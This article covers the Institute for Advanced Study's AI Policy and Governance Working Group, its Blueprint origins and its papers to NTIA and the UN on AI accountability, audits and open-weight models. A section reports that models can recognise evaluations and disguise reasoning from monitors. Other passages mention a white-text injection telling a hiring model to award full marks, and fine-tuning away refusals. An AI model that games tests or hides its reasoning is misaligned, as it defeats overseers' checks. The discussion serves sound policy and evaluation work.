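# The AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study

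## The working group, its members and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group is made up of researchers, AI company employees, former officials and advocates who write joint advice to governments on artificial intelligence. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist of science and technology, convened it in 2023 at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. The working group is part of the Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab, Nelson's research group at the Institute. It published three papers between June 2023 and March 2024. Two went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, one on accountability for AI systems and one on AI models that anyone can download. The other paper, on global governance, went to the United Nations.

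Nelson has been on the Institute's faculty since 2019. From 2021 to 2023, she was also deputy assistant to President Biden and held senior posts at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, including acting director (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*). She left in February 2023. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, an Oxford podcast (Nelson and Green, 2026), she recalls that policymakers then needed guidance on AI but were getting contradictory messages from experts in "warring camps". She started the group with colleagues from industry, particularly Google DeepMind, and recruited members from those camps.

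### The Blueprint

Nelson brought with her the document she had led at the White House, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. It consists of five principles, which the Computing Research Association's *White House Announces New Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) lists by their official names:

- Safe and Effective Systems
- Algorithmic Discrimination Protections
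- Data Privacy
- Notice and Explanation
- Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback

The last two need the most explanation. If a lender uses an algorithm to decide on a mortgage, the applicant should know that, and should be able to reach a person who can reconsider a bad result. Nelson compares not having such a person to a phone menu where the caller presses zero, harder and harder, and nobody answers.

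The Blueprint's technical companion is 41 pages long, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. For each principle, it explains why the principle matters, what people should expect of an automated system, and how an organisation can put the principle into practice.

In *About this Document*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described the Blueprint as a non-binding white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It changed no statute and did not require any agency or company to comply. It also gave no new legal claims to people harmed by a faulty algorithm, such as an applicant wrongly turned down for a mortgage.

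So any influence had to come by other routes. Hendrix credits the Blueprint with informing Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Nelson claims more broadly that the document has become a kind of "civic infrastructure". She says teachers use it in schools, Harvard Business School has a case study on it, and people who object to being stuck with a machine can point to it. She is judging her own work, and changes in public expectations are hard to measure. But the influence she describes doesn't depend on who holds the White House, which mattered after January 2025, when a new administration took a different course.

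Nelson's team began work on the Blueprint with an article in *Wired* that ended with a White House email address, and got fewer replies than they expected. They held online roundtables with civil society groups, and everyone on the team kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to whoever asked. The callers included company staff, academics, rabbis and high school students. After nearly a year of this, the team had a draft. Nelson says nothing in it was new to people who worked on AI policy, but it was new for the White House to say it, and in language that assumed no expertise.

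The Blueprint's first principle concerns safety, a word whose meaning was soon contested. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the Blueprint's usage to conventional safety science, which aims to prevent unintended harm, including discrimination, through audits and careful limits on a system's use. By the spring of 2023, many people instead used "AI safety" to mean keeping very capable future systems under control.

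### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Three public documents from 2023 show the dispute. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. In May, a group of AI executives and researchers signed a 22-word statement warning of a "risk of extinction". In June, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, an academic meeting for people who study bias and accountability in computing, replied with its own statement. VentureBeat reported that more than 150 people signed it, including Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of the working group who had advised the White House on the Blueprint.

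The signatories of the June statement were concerned about concrete harms to people alive now from systems such as biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. Researchers have spent years learning how to audit such systems, so a legislature could act at once with existing tools. Many in this camp also held that talk of extinction did damage by drawing attention away from those already being harmed, an objection that Venzke (2024) records in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*. Some were not satisfied even by a broader definition of safety. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described AI safety as covering threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023) still objected, in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, that her speech tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI". Brian Chen is policy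 director of Data & Society, a research organisation whose executive director, Janet Haven, belongs to the working group.

The argument for putting catastrophic risk first is that catastrophes can't be reversed. A court or regulator can find a biased hiring tool, stop it and compensate some of the people it hurt. Nobody can do that after an engineered pandemic, or after losing control of systems more capable than their makers. Regulators usually write rules after people have been hurt, which is too late in the cases that matter most, so even a modest probability of catastrophe justifies work in advance. People can accept this argument without thinking bias trivial, but they have to spend money and political effort on events that have not happened, relying on experts who disagree about how likely those events are.

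The two camps disagreed less than their tone suggested, since both arguments can be sound at once. They were competing for attention, research money and the right to set the agenda. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges the past conflict and finds significant overlap in what the camps want from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without an arbitrary line between safety work and work on bias or privacy. That seems right, but an agency with forty evaluators would still have to decide how many should test for bias in benefits decisions and how many should test whether a system helps with biological weapons.

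The working group responded to the quarrel over present harms and future risks with a paragraph that appears, reworded, in all three of its papers. In the first, the working group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), the members say that present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserve the federal government's urgent attention. That September, the working group's *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023) changed "uncertain" to "neglected" and added respect for people's rights, a phrase from the Blueprint, to the public's expectation of safety. The working group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models* (2024) dropped "neglected" as well.

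The paragraph doesn't rank the harms or estimate how likely they are. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can sign it, because an unlikely risk may still deserve attention, and someone who thinks extinction is the only issue that matters can agree that a biased algorithm does harm without changing that view. The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group*, the group's home page, extends the same idea to a continuum of concerns, from discrimination and job loss through security and the erosion of democracy to "catastrophic outcomes". The agreement is too limited for a government to draw up a budget from it, but it was enough to bring people together to look for measures that would help with either kind of harm, such as independent testing of AI systems. Nelson used it the same way in public when she shared the conference's statement about present harms and,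 later that day, followed it with the group's sentence about both kinds.

### Thick alignment and "AI Safety on Whose Terms?"

The diplomacy drew on Nelson's theory of alignment, the field's term for getting AI systems to do what people want, in keeping with human values. In an October 2023 lecture at Oxford, she called the usual approach too thin and proposed "thick alignment" instead.

The terms "thin" and "thick" come from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, a founder of the Institute's School of Social Science, who took them from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, a thin description records that a boy's eyelid closed, while a thick description establishes whether he twitched, winked at a friend or was making fun of someone else's wink, which requires knowing the people and their customs. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra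 Nelson* explains that, by analogy, thin alignment means encoding values into a system by technical means. Thick alignment adds the study of how people use the system, who profits from it, who holds power over whom, and what it means to those involved. Throughout its work, the group uses "sociotechnical" to refer to this approach, which treats an AI system together with the people, institutions and setting in which it operates.

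Nelson uses chatbots as her example. A developer feeds a model a range of expected questions, gets reliable answers and releases it. People then use it as a therapist or a companion, and some young users have come to serious harm. Nelson argues that these uses were entirely human and that developers could have thought about them beforehand. She models the remedy on the research programme on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. When a Chinese scientist edited human genes, the international community was able to condemn it almost immediately because the issues had already been debated for years.

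Nelson concedes that all this discussion did not stop the experiment. Quick agreement that something has gone wrong would be useful for chatbots, because more cases will follow, but it would do little about the irreversible disasters that worry the other camp.

Brian Christian, a member of the working group who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, a book about AI alignment research, spoke at the group's first public event. According to an attendee's notes, published as *2023-06-06 at IAS* (2023), he said that methods which train a model on human ratings assume an average set of values and treat disagreement between people as noise. He added that the alignment researchers he knew were now reading political science.

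Nelson put the argument more sharply in July 2023, in a *Science* editorial with Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) starts with the rush to adopt large language models and the hopes many people were placing in AI safety. Big companies were reportedly investing in that field while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models. Priorities were hardening, and Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate to the critical questions. They concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit AI's current and potential dangers. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar sums up the aim as placing the technical risks within the larger social systems around them.

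The word "only" makes the editorial's claim a strong one. A technical researcher could answer that a model that deceives its testers is dangerous whoever deploys it, and that no amount of social analysis will detect the deception. The best defense of the editorial is that someone must also act on the finding, and whether anyone does depends on who ran the test, how badly the company wants to release the model and who has the authority to stop it. Both points seem correct, and together they support a more modest conclusion than the editorial's. The working group takes a more modest position in its own papers, where it asks for both technical tests of dangerous capabilities and assessments of social impact. Lazar is not on the Institute's list of members, and the editorial represents only the views of its two authors.

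### Members and signatures

As of 23 December 2025, the Institute listed 37 members. Those from technology companies included Dorothy Chou and William Isaac, who worked at Google DeepMind; Deep Ganguli, a research scientist at Anthropic; and Miranda Bogen, who was at Meta when the group first met. University members included Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College, who had also served in the White House science office; Rishi Bommasani of Stanford; and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who also sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Karine Perset worked at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments have adopted. James Phillips had been a special adviser to the British prime minister.

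Members' outlooks vary even more widely. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who now funds work on catastrophic risk, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The list also includes Haven, Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, who is known for audits that exposed bias in commercial facial analysis.

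| Paper | Recipient | Public event shortly before | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accountability, 12 June 2023 | NTIA | Princeton, 6 June | 21 |
| Global governance, 30 September 2023 | UN Envoy on Technology | New York, 20 September | 17 |
| Open models, 27 March 2024 | NTIA | Honolulu, 14 March | 23 |

Eight people signed all three papers: Nelson, Chou, Isaac, Toner, Marc Aidinoff, Stephanie Ifayemi, Sébastien Krier and Irene Solaiman. Ten signed two and seventeen signed one. Andrew Strait and David Krueger, both on the Institute's list, signed none.

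Members who did not sign a paper did not necessarily disagree with it. The membership list is from late 2025, so some may have joined after a given paper was published, and others may have been busy or had an employer who objected. Still, the signatures qualify the story of reconciliation. Neither Hendrycks nor Tallinn signed the first paper, and Tallinn first signed one in September. It was March 2024 before the head of the organisation behind the extinction statement signed the same document as Venkatasubramanian, who had signed the reply to that statement. That document was about open models, a subject on which one might have expected the two camps to disagree most.

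Every paper carries a note that members take part in their personal capacities and do not speak for their employers. The note is close to a formality for a professor, but it changes what can be inferred from the signature of someone at an AI company. In June 2023 Chou and Isaac signed a recommendation that government mandate access to the inner workings of consequential AI systems. Google was not bound by it and remained free to argue the opposite. An official at NTIA could conclude that informed people inside a leading company thought the idea workable, but not that the company would accept it. The note probably made such signatures possible. The conflict of interest remains, since people who sign in a personal capacity still draw their salaries, and Google DeepMind staff helped to start the group.

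### Meetings, money and later work

Christine Custis, a computer scientist and fellow at the Lab, helps to plan the meetings and write up the results. In Civic Science Fellows' *Centering the Humanity in Technology* (2025), she explains that each formal meeting pairs private sessions with public ones. These sessions seem to have fed into the papers, each of which is dated within two weeks after a public event (see table). In New York, the panel on global governance consisted of the former US ambassador Karen Kornbluh, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the Nigerian minister Olatunbosun Tijani and the law professor Tim Wu. The group thanked all four in its paper to the United Nations ten days later. The Honolulu event was about the open sharing of AI models, and its panel included a teacher from a local school. Custis recalls that educators there described how they used generative AI and what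 they feared from it, and that artists asked what would become of their work. She uses the term "impacted non-users" for people who are affected by AI systems but never use one.

It is less clear how the private sessions produced agreed text. The Institute's page on the group describes no voting rule or drafting procedure, and the papers list only who signed. Aidinoff, a historian who was a research associate at the Institute from 2023 to 2025, discusses the practical side of such collaboration in an article for the Institute, *Working Together in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The group's page also names no funder for the group, though the Rita Allen Foundation and the Kavli Foundation pay for Custis's fellowship, and partners such as the New York Public Library and Honolulu's Shangri La museum co-hosted events.

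All three papers were responses to outside calls for comments, on schedules the group did not set. Custis said in February 2025 that the group was looking at "how we can set strategy instead of just reacting." No paper had followed by the end of that year. The Institute's list in April 2025 ended at March 2024, and there was nothing newer on the group's page in December. Members continued to work together under their own names. Nelson, Tallinn, Hendrycks and Rumman Chowdhury signed the Manhattan Declaration of September 2024, a call for a shared global scientific understanding of AI that is listed among the Lab's *Publications* on the Institute's site.

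On 18 December 2024 Nelson chaired a panel at the British Academy in London on human agency and AI, with Chou, the MP Chi Onwurah, the philosopher John Tasioulas and the designer Julian Bleecker. The Institute names the Academy as its partner. *2024-12-09 Blog Archive* (2024), from Bleecker's studio Near Future Laboratory, also credits Google DeepMind and the working group. On 6 November 2025 the group organised a discussion in Oxford about governments that regulate AI while relying on it to run public services. The Institute for Ethics in AI announced it as *AI and the State* (2025). The panel included Strait, a member who had signed nothing but was clearly taking part, and who was by then at the UK's AI Security Institute.

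That event was part of the group's current project, which Nelson described to Green. Companies badly want government contracts because these are large and tend to lock the buyer in for years, so governments have leverage when they buy. Her model is the advance commitment that governments made to buy Covid vaccines, which reduced the manufacturers' risk and got the public something it needed. A government buying AI could similarly make its purchase conditional on a stated public benefit, such as better access to health information. Vaccine buyers knew what they wanted and could count the doses, whereas a ministry buying AI would first have to define the benefit and then find a way to check that it had been delivered.

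## Evaluation, access and disclosure as the basis of accountability

The first of the three papers answered NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which asked what would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective and safe. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group submitted its comment on 12 June 2023, the deadline. The group starts from the claim that no AI system is trustworthy by nature. Whoever designs or deploys one must show through evaluation that it is safe and effective. Companies have reasons to evaluate their own products leniently, so outsiders need to evaluate them too, which they often can't do properly without access. Their findings then have to reach people who can act on them. Accountability includes all of these steps, as well as consequences for a company that fails.

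### Evaluating a hiring system

To see how the scheme would work, suppose a federal agency gets 10,000 applications for clerical jobs, half from men and half from women. It buys a system that scores each application out of 100. The agency then interviews everyone who scores above 70.

The working group recommends three kinds of assessment. A capability assessment measures how well the system does its job on average and what it could do in exceptional cases. To measure the average, an evaluator could have the system score the old applications of clerks who already work at the agency, then check whether the high scorers are good at the job. The exceptional cases matter because a model may have abilities that nobody asked for, such as guessing from a résumé that an applicant is pregnant. Evaluators can bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further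 on chosen examples.

A robustness assessment checks whether the system still behaves acceptably in unusual or worst-case conditions. The evaluator could add a two-year gap to a résumé that scores well, or swap in a foreign university, since systems often fail on groups that were rare in their training data. The assessment also covers the developer's safeguards. If the developer stripped names from the training data to prevent bias, the evaluator would check whether hobbies or colleges still lower women's scores.

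An impact assessment forecasts the effects of a particular deployment beforehand and measures them afterwards. Suppose 1,500 of the men (30%) and 1,050 of the women (21%) get interviews. The women's rate is then 70% of the men's. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators have long suspected discrimination when this ratio is below 80%. The developer could not have found this result in its own laboratory, because it depends on who applied and where the agency set its cut-off.

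The comment lists four methods for such work. In benchmarking, the evaluator runs the system on a standard set of résumés and compares the scores with known answers. In red teaming, people attack the system, perhaps by hiding an instruction in white text that tells the model to award full marks. User testing would show whether recruiters understand the scores and ever overrule them. In a use-case study, the agency would try the system in one office before using it everywhere.

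### Access for outside evaluators

A vendor's terms of use may forbid outside researchers from testing its hiring system. The working group calls these "no audit" clauses a significant barrier and urges the federal government to scrutinise them, but it doesn't ask for a ban. A rival company could pose as a safety researcher to learn trade secrets, so the group wants the government to weigh the clauses' advantages as well. It also wants the government to mandate access to systems used in high-stakes areas and encourage it elsewhere through tax breaks or purchasing.

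How much access evaluators need depends on what they want to find out. Ellen Goodman, a law professor and the principal author of NTIA's later *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), observes that inputs and outputs may be enough to check for discrimination. For the hiring system, an auditor could submit 5,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex. According to comments collected in the report, assessing how much damage a malicious user could do with an advanced language model may take far more access. The working group proposes special credentials for auditors who need deeper access, and notes that they will also need documents and interviews with key staff.

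The researcher with the paired résumés could still face a lawsuit, so the members ask the government to consider a narrow "safe harbor" for good-faith audits. It would also protect companies that fix the problems an audit finds. The model is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which a lender that tests itself for discrimination and corrects the problem can keep the results out of court. A company will look harder for faults if finding them doesn't expose it to a lawsuit, but a rejected applicant may need that evidence to sue. The members also want audit results made public, which is hard to reconcile with a privilege that keeps them confidential. They leave the details to the government.

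Someone also has to pay the auditors and check their work. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned NTIA that companies may choose lenient auditors over rigorous ones. The working group suggests an oversight board like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to regulate the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version would assess auditors' qualifications, oversee their training materials and help settle conflicts of interest.

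Its other suggestion comes from the Department of Defense. A government agency buying an AI system could hire an independent evaluator at the same time. The agency would then have money for the evaluation from the start, and the evaluator would answer to the buyer rather than the vendor. This addresses the problem of lenient auditors more directly than a board would, but only for systems that governments buy.

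### Disclosure and what follows from it

The comment draws on the Blueprint most directly in its rules for documentation. At a minimum, developers would have to include the "reporting" components that the Blueprint's technical companion sets out for each of its five principles. The hiring vendor, for instance, would have to report on discrimination and on how an applicant can reach a human. The members also recommend model cards, which are short standard documents on a model's intended uses, performance and limits. They recommend "reward reports" too, which track what a system is optimising for as its developer changes it. They also want developers to disclose energy use.

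Publication alone wouldn't change the women's results. Policymakers might therefore set a deadline for the company's response, keep a central registry of audits that the public can consult on request, or require auditors to report to a regulator. Incident databases would record harms that appear after release, so another agency considering the same hiring system could learn what happened at the first. Independent bodies could certify systems whose makers disclose responsibly, along the lines of Singapore's AI Verify testing programme, and agencies could refuse to buy uncertified systems.

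These measures put pressure on the vendor but do little for the 450 women who would have had interviews if women had succeeded at the same rate as men. Data & Society, Janet Haven's organisation, paid more attention to people in their position in its own comment that day. In that comment, *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023) asked for mandatory means of redress and a statutory right for the public to inspect algorithmic systems and demand changes.

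The working group goes beyond the Blueprint in the risks it wants evaluators to look for. It names "bias, misalignment, dangerous capabilities, or potential misuse" in a single list. Dangerous capabilities include skills that could help someone carry out an attack. The comment reproduces a table from each side of the field, one from a paper on extreme risks and the other from the paper that introduced model cards. Both sides can use the same procedure because it only specifies how to look for a harm and whom to tell. Using the same procedure becomes harder when the finding is itself dangerous. Publishing how a hiring system disadvantages women helps almost everyone, but publishing the details of how a model helped a tester plan an attack could help an attacker.

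### The case against relying on audits

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, also filed a comment on 12 June. Nelson was a distinguished senior fellow there too, so the disagreement was among colleagues. Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023) expected audits and certifications to play a key part at first but thought them insufficient on their own. They quoted *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, in which Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West (2023) argued against making audits and access to company data the "primary policy response" to harm from AI. Kak and Myers West lead the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

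They object that audits leave that power where it is. Suppose half the employers in a city use the same hiring system. An auditor may confirm that it treats men and women alike, but an applicant whom it wrongly marks down still loses the chance to work for half the city's employers. The audit also rests on the assumption that software should be scoring applicants at all. The AI Now Institute adds that audits, including sociotechnical ones, put the main burden on those with the fewest resources. It also says sociotechnical audits are prone to vague benchmarks, a criticism that applies directly to the working group's approach. Conner and colleagues instead wanted direct regulation, with privacy and antitrust laws, government review of some high-risk systems before deployment, and bans on certain dangerous uses.

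The working group's best reply is that it never presents audits as a complete answer. The members write that no single intervention will be fully effective, and they concede that their measures "may not guarantee accountability". Mandated access and government-funded evaluators would also shift some of the burden away from those least able to carry it. Regulators need evidence in any case. A government that wants to ban a type of hiring system will have a stronger argument, in court and in public, if independent evaluators have shown what the system does.

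That answers the charge that audits are useless, but AI Now worries more about their political effect. A legislature that has passed an audit law may feel that it has dealt with AI, and companies may prefer an audit to a ban. The working group says little about this. It mentions the danger that large companies will consolidate their power, but its only antitrust request is for provisions that would let companies share safety concerns with one another. Conner and colleagues wanted antitrust law to do more. Their request is compatible with the working group's but, unlike it, would reduce companies' market power.

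Several business groups told NTIA that it was too early to require audits because nobody had agreed on standards, and the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Large companies can afford that more easily than start-ups, so AI Now and the Chamber both had grounds to fear that audits would favour the biggest firms. The working group proposes affordable certification fees and joint funding by government and industry. Joint funding would help small companies, but it would also give industry a say in how its own scrutiny is funded.

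### NTIA's report and the question of influence

NTIA published its conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) on 27 March 2024, the same date as the working group's paper on open models. The report records more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from private individuals. Nearly half of these individuals were alarmed about the use of copyrighted work to train AI, a subject the report barely covers. Industry accounted for about 48% of the roughly 175 comments from organisations and people writing for institutions.

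In NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), accountability starts with disclosure, documentation and access, which make evaluation possible. Evaluation then leads to consequences through liability, regulation and the market. The working group makes a similar argument, but the report's treatment of consequences is much stronger. Goodman warns that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable, and devotes a chapter to what courts, regulators and customers could do with the information.

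| Subject | Working group, June 2023 | NTIA, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Encourage or require it for all developers and deployers | Require independent evaluation of high-risk systems, as needed |
| Access | Mandate it for consequential systems | Support suitable access, with safeguards |
| Government purchases | Consider hiring an independent evaluator with each AI contract | Require contractors to follow sound governance practices |
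| Auditors | Consider an oversight board | Write guidelines, including certification standards |
| Safe harbor | Consider a narrow one for researchers and companies | Leave it as an open question |
| Public records | Incident databases and a possible registry of audits | Possible registries of incidents, audits and high-risk deployments |

Goodman cites the working group in at least eleven footnotes, on topics including access, model cards and the certification of auditors. She also quotes it twice in the main text without naming it there, once on the value of an incident database and once on a registry of audits. NTIA staff therefore read the comment and found it useful. It is much harder to tell whether it changed their minds, because the footnotes often list several commenters who made similar points, and because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already committed the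 government to more testing.

Working group members' ideas also reached NTIA outside the joint comment. Goodman cites research on outside audits by Deborah Raji and Daniel Ho, congressional testimony by Rumman Chowdhury, and a definition of foundation models from a paper by Rishi Bommasani and others. If the members' ideas shaped the report, the joint comment may have added little to what they had already published separately.

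NTIA's adoption of a distinctive proposal from the comment would be better evidence of influence. The strongest candidate is the proposal to hire an evaluator alongside each contract. Goodman quotes it at length in a footnote, but on contracting NTIA recommends only that suppliers adopt sound practices. The working group seems to have helped state a position that many others already shared, and NTIA seems to have passed over the group's most original idea.

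### After January 2025

NTIA's report was advice to the rest of the government, and several of its recommendations built on Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications*, which the company BABL AI updated in March 2026, Werner (2024) still ranks NTIA's report among the most comprehensive federal efforts to define AI accountability. BABL AI sells audits, so it has an interest in that judgement, and the ranking does not show whether anyone followed the report's recommendations.

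In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects, which would cover many government hiring systems. That July the administration's AI Action Plan called for an "evaluations ecosystem". These policies keep much of the working group's first step, but agencies' testing of the systems they buy does not give outside researchers a right to test them too.

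Only Congress could have given the whole scheme a firmer legal basis. Nelson gave a statement in October 2023 to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings on possible legislation. After the forums, a bipartisan group of senators released a nonbinding policy roadmap in May 2024. Outsiders do examine some of the most capable systems. The independent evaluator METR, for example, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But when outside testing depends on a developer's cooperation, it is weakest at companies that would rather not be examined, which are the ones the working group most wanted tested.

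### Models that recognise tests

Better access would not solve another problem that the members raised in 2023. They warned that highly capable systems were "increasingly able to detect what they are being evaluated for" and to change their behaviour accordingly. The evidence at the time was thin. The comment links to a December 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, but this is very different from recognising a test.

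The warning looks much better founded now. Developers and outside researchers have since reported that recent models can sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them. Models can also learn to disguise their reasoning when training penalises what a monitor finds there. Both findings make good results harder to interpret, though neither proves that a model which does well on a given test has recognised it as a test. If a new model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in a simulated workplace, an outsider couldn't easily tell how much of that improvement would carry over to a real workplace.

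The problem affects some evaluations much more than others. An auditor of the hiring system can compare interview rates for thousands of real applicants, and those records would be the same whether or not the system could detect a test. This strengthens the working group's case for evaluation after release. But such evidence comes too late for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator has to find that danger beforehand, through tests that the model may detect.

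## Open models and degrees of access

Testing before release matters most when nobody can reverse the release, as with open foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. It is open if anyone can download its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter and share the model.

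In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The following February, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) asked the public about the risks and benefits of making weights widely available, and what the government should do about them. NTIA also asked how soon open models catch up with closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread.

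### The case for release and the case for restriction

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so that patient records never leave the building. A linguist can adapt one to a language that no large company serves. Researchers, including those the developer would never have invited, can study why the model behaves as it does. Without open models, they would all depend on a handful of companies that can raise prices or refuse access. A government that blocked release would strengthen those companies and lose much outside scrutiny. It would also gain little safety if developers in other countries kept publishing. Some people also consider a ban unlawful. The Abundance Institute (2024), a think tank that favours new technology, told NTIA that publishing weights is protected speech, though some lawyers dispute this.

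Supporters of restriction argue that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. A company can train a model to refuse to help with an attack, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a new model. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, but the developer can then see what users are doing, block accounts and fix the weakness. It can't do any of this when the model is running on someone else's computer.

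A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Even if a developer uses an ordinary website and later deletes the file, people who downloaded the weights can go on sharing them. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, whereas the government can lift a mistaken restriction after the loss of some months of research and business. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a single mistaken release might be enough to enable an attack.

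These arguments are strongest for different models. Almost nobody wants to restrict a small translation model, and few people would publish a model they knew could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The dispute is about the models in between and who bears the burden of proof.

### Marginal risk

Both sides mostly agree on judging open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. The working group took its definition from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others. Suppose that of 1,000 novices trying to break into a small company's network, 20 would succeed with a search engine, 30 with a closed model, and 50 with an open model stripped of its safeguards. The marginal risk of opening the model is the 20 additional break-ins compared with the closed model.

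NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must be greater than that from the same kind of model with closed weights, greater than that from smaller models and from technology other than AI, and additional to the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition makes sense, because restricting a new model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But small increases in risk can add up. If last year's open model already allowed 45 break-ins, this year's adds only five. Ten such releases would add 50, and a test applied to each release separately might pass them all. NTIA rightly warns that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another, but that doesn't settle which release an official should object to.

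Researchers also mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that a model should have been withheld may come only after its release. Evidence for openness is delayed too, because a model's benefits can't be measured until people have used it.

### Friction, stages and controlled access

In June 2023, the working group remarked in passing that some open-source practices might need limits. Its comment of 27 March 2024 is more supportive of openness. It recommends a "policy bias towards openness" with "precautionary friction" (small delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release) rather than wholesale restrictions.

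The members also object to NTIA's focus on weights. A company can publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret, so a researcher who finds that the model is biased may never learn why. Another can keep its weights private but let outsiders examine much of the rest. The members therefore want officials to ask what a developer shares, how, and with whom.

Developers can share a model gradually through staged release, giving a few people access first and more people later while watching for trouble at each step. Irene Solaiman, who signed the comment, was lead author of OpenAI's report on an early attempt. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. It published the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by present standards, which made it an easy case.

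Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets chosen people do particular things with the model. An epidemiologist, for example, might fine-tune it on hospital data without being able to copy it. Structured access doesn't have to lead to full release. The working group would choose who gets access according to the danger. For nuclear or biological weapons, it wants a small group of specialists and authorised bodies, because the work may involve classified knowledge. For bias and other effects on society, it wants many more people involved, including academics and civil society groups.

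As in their accountability paper, the members want any such scheme to require developers to share information with evaluators. This would include what the hosting platform allows and, where appropriate, training data, versions of the model saved during training, and logs of how people use it. They acknowledge that some details would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained them, and leave the rules on access to this information for later.

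They also propose a shared register of AI vulnerabilities, modeled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number so that everyone who uses the software can check for it. If one developer discovered that a certain string of characters switches off its model's safeguards, an "AI CVE" would let other developers test their own models for the same weakness. This would work well for closed models, which their developers can repair centrally. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies stay in circulation, and their owners could learn from a detailed register entry which attacks still work on them.

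The working group suggests testing these proposals through pilot programmes with little bureaucracy. It concedes that the pilots could be slow and that nobody has settled who would pay for them or who would be liable if something went wrong. Joining would be voluntary, which seems inconsistent with compulsory disclosure, because a company that disliked the disclosure rules could decline to take part.

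### What a threshold consists of

If friction depends on risk, someone has to decide which models get more of it. In the comment, the members divide a threshold into four parts: what it is meant to capture, the metric that stands in for that, the value that triggers an action, and the action itself. Arguments about thresholds often confuse these parts. Someone who thinks a value is too low may actually object to the action, and would accept the same value if the action were only filling in a form.

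Biden's executive order provides an example. It was meant to capture the most capable models. Its metric was the number of calculations used in training, its value was 10^26 operations, and its action was a duty to report to the government on the model and its safety tests. A common estimate of the calculations is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 arises because the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) when it processes a token, and about four more when it works out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

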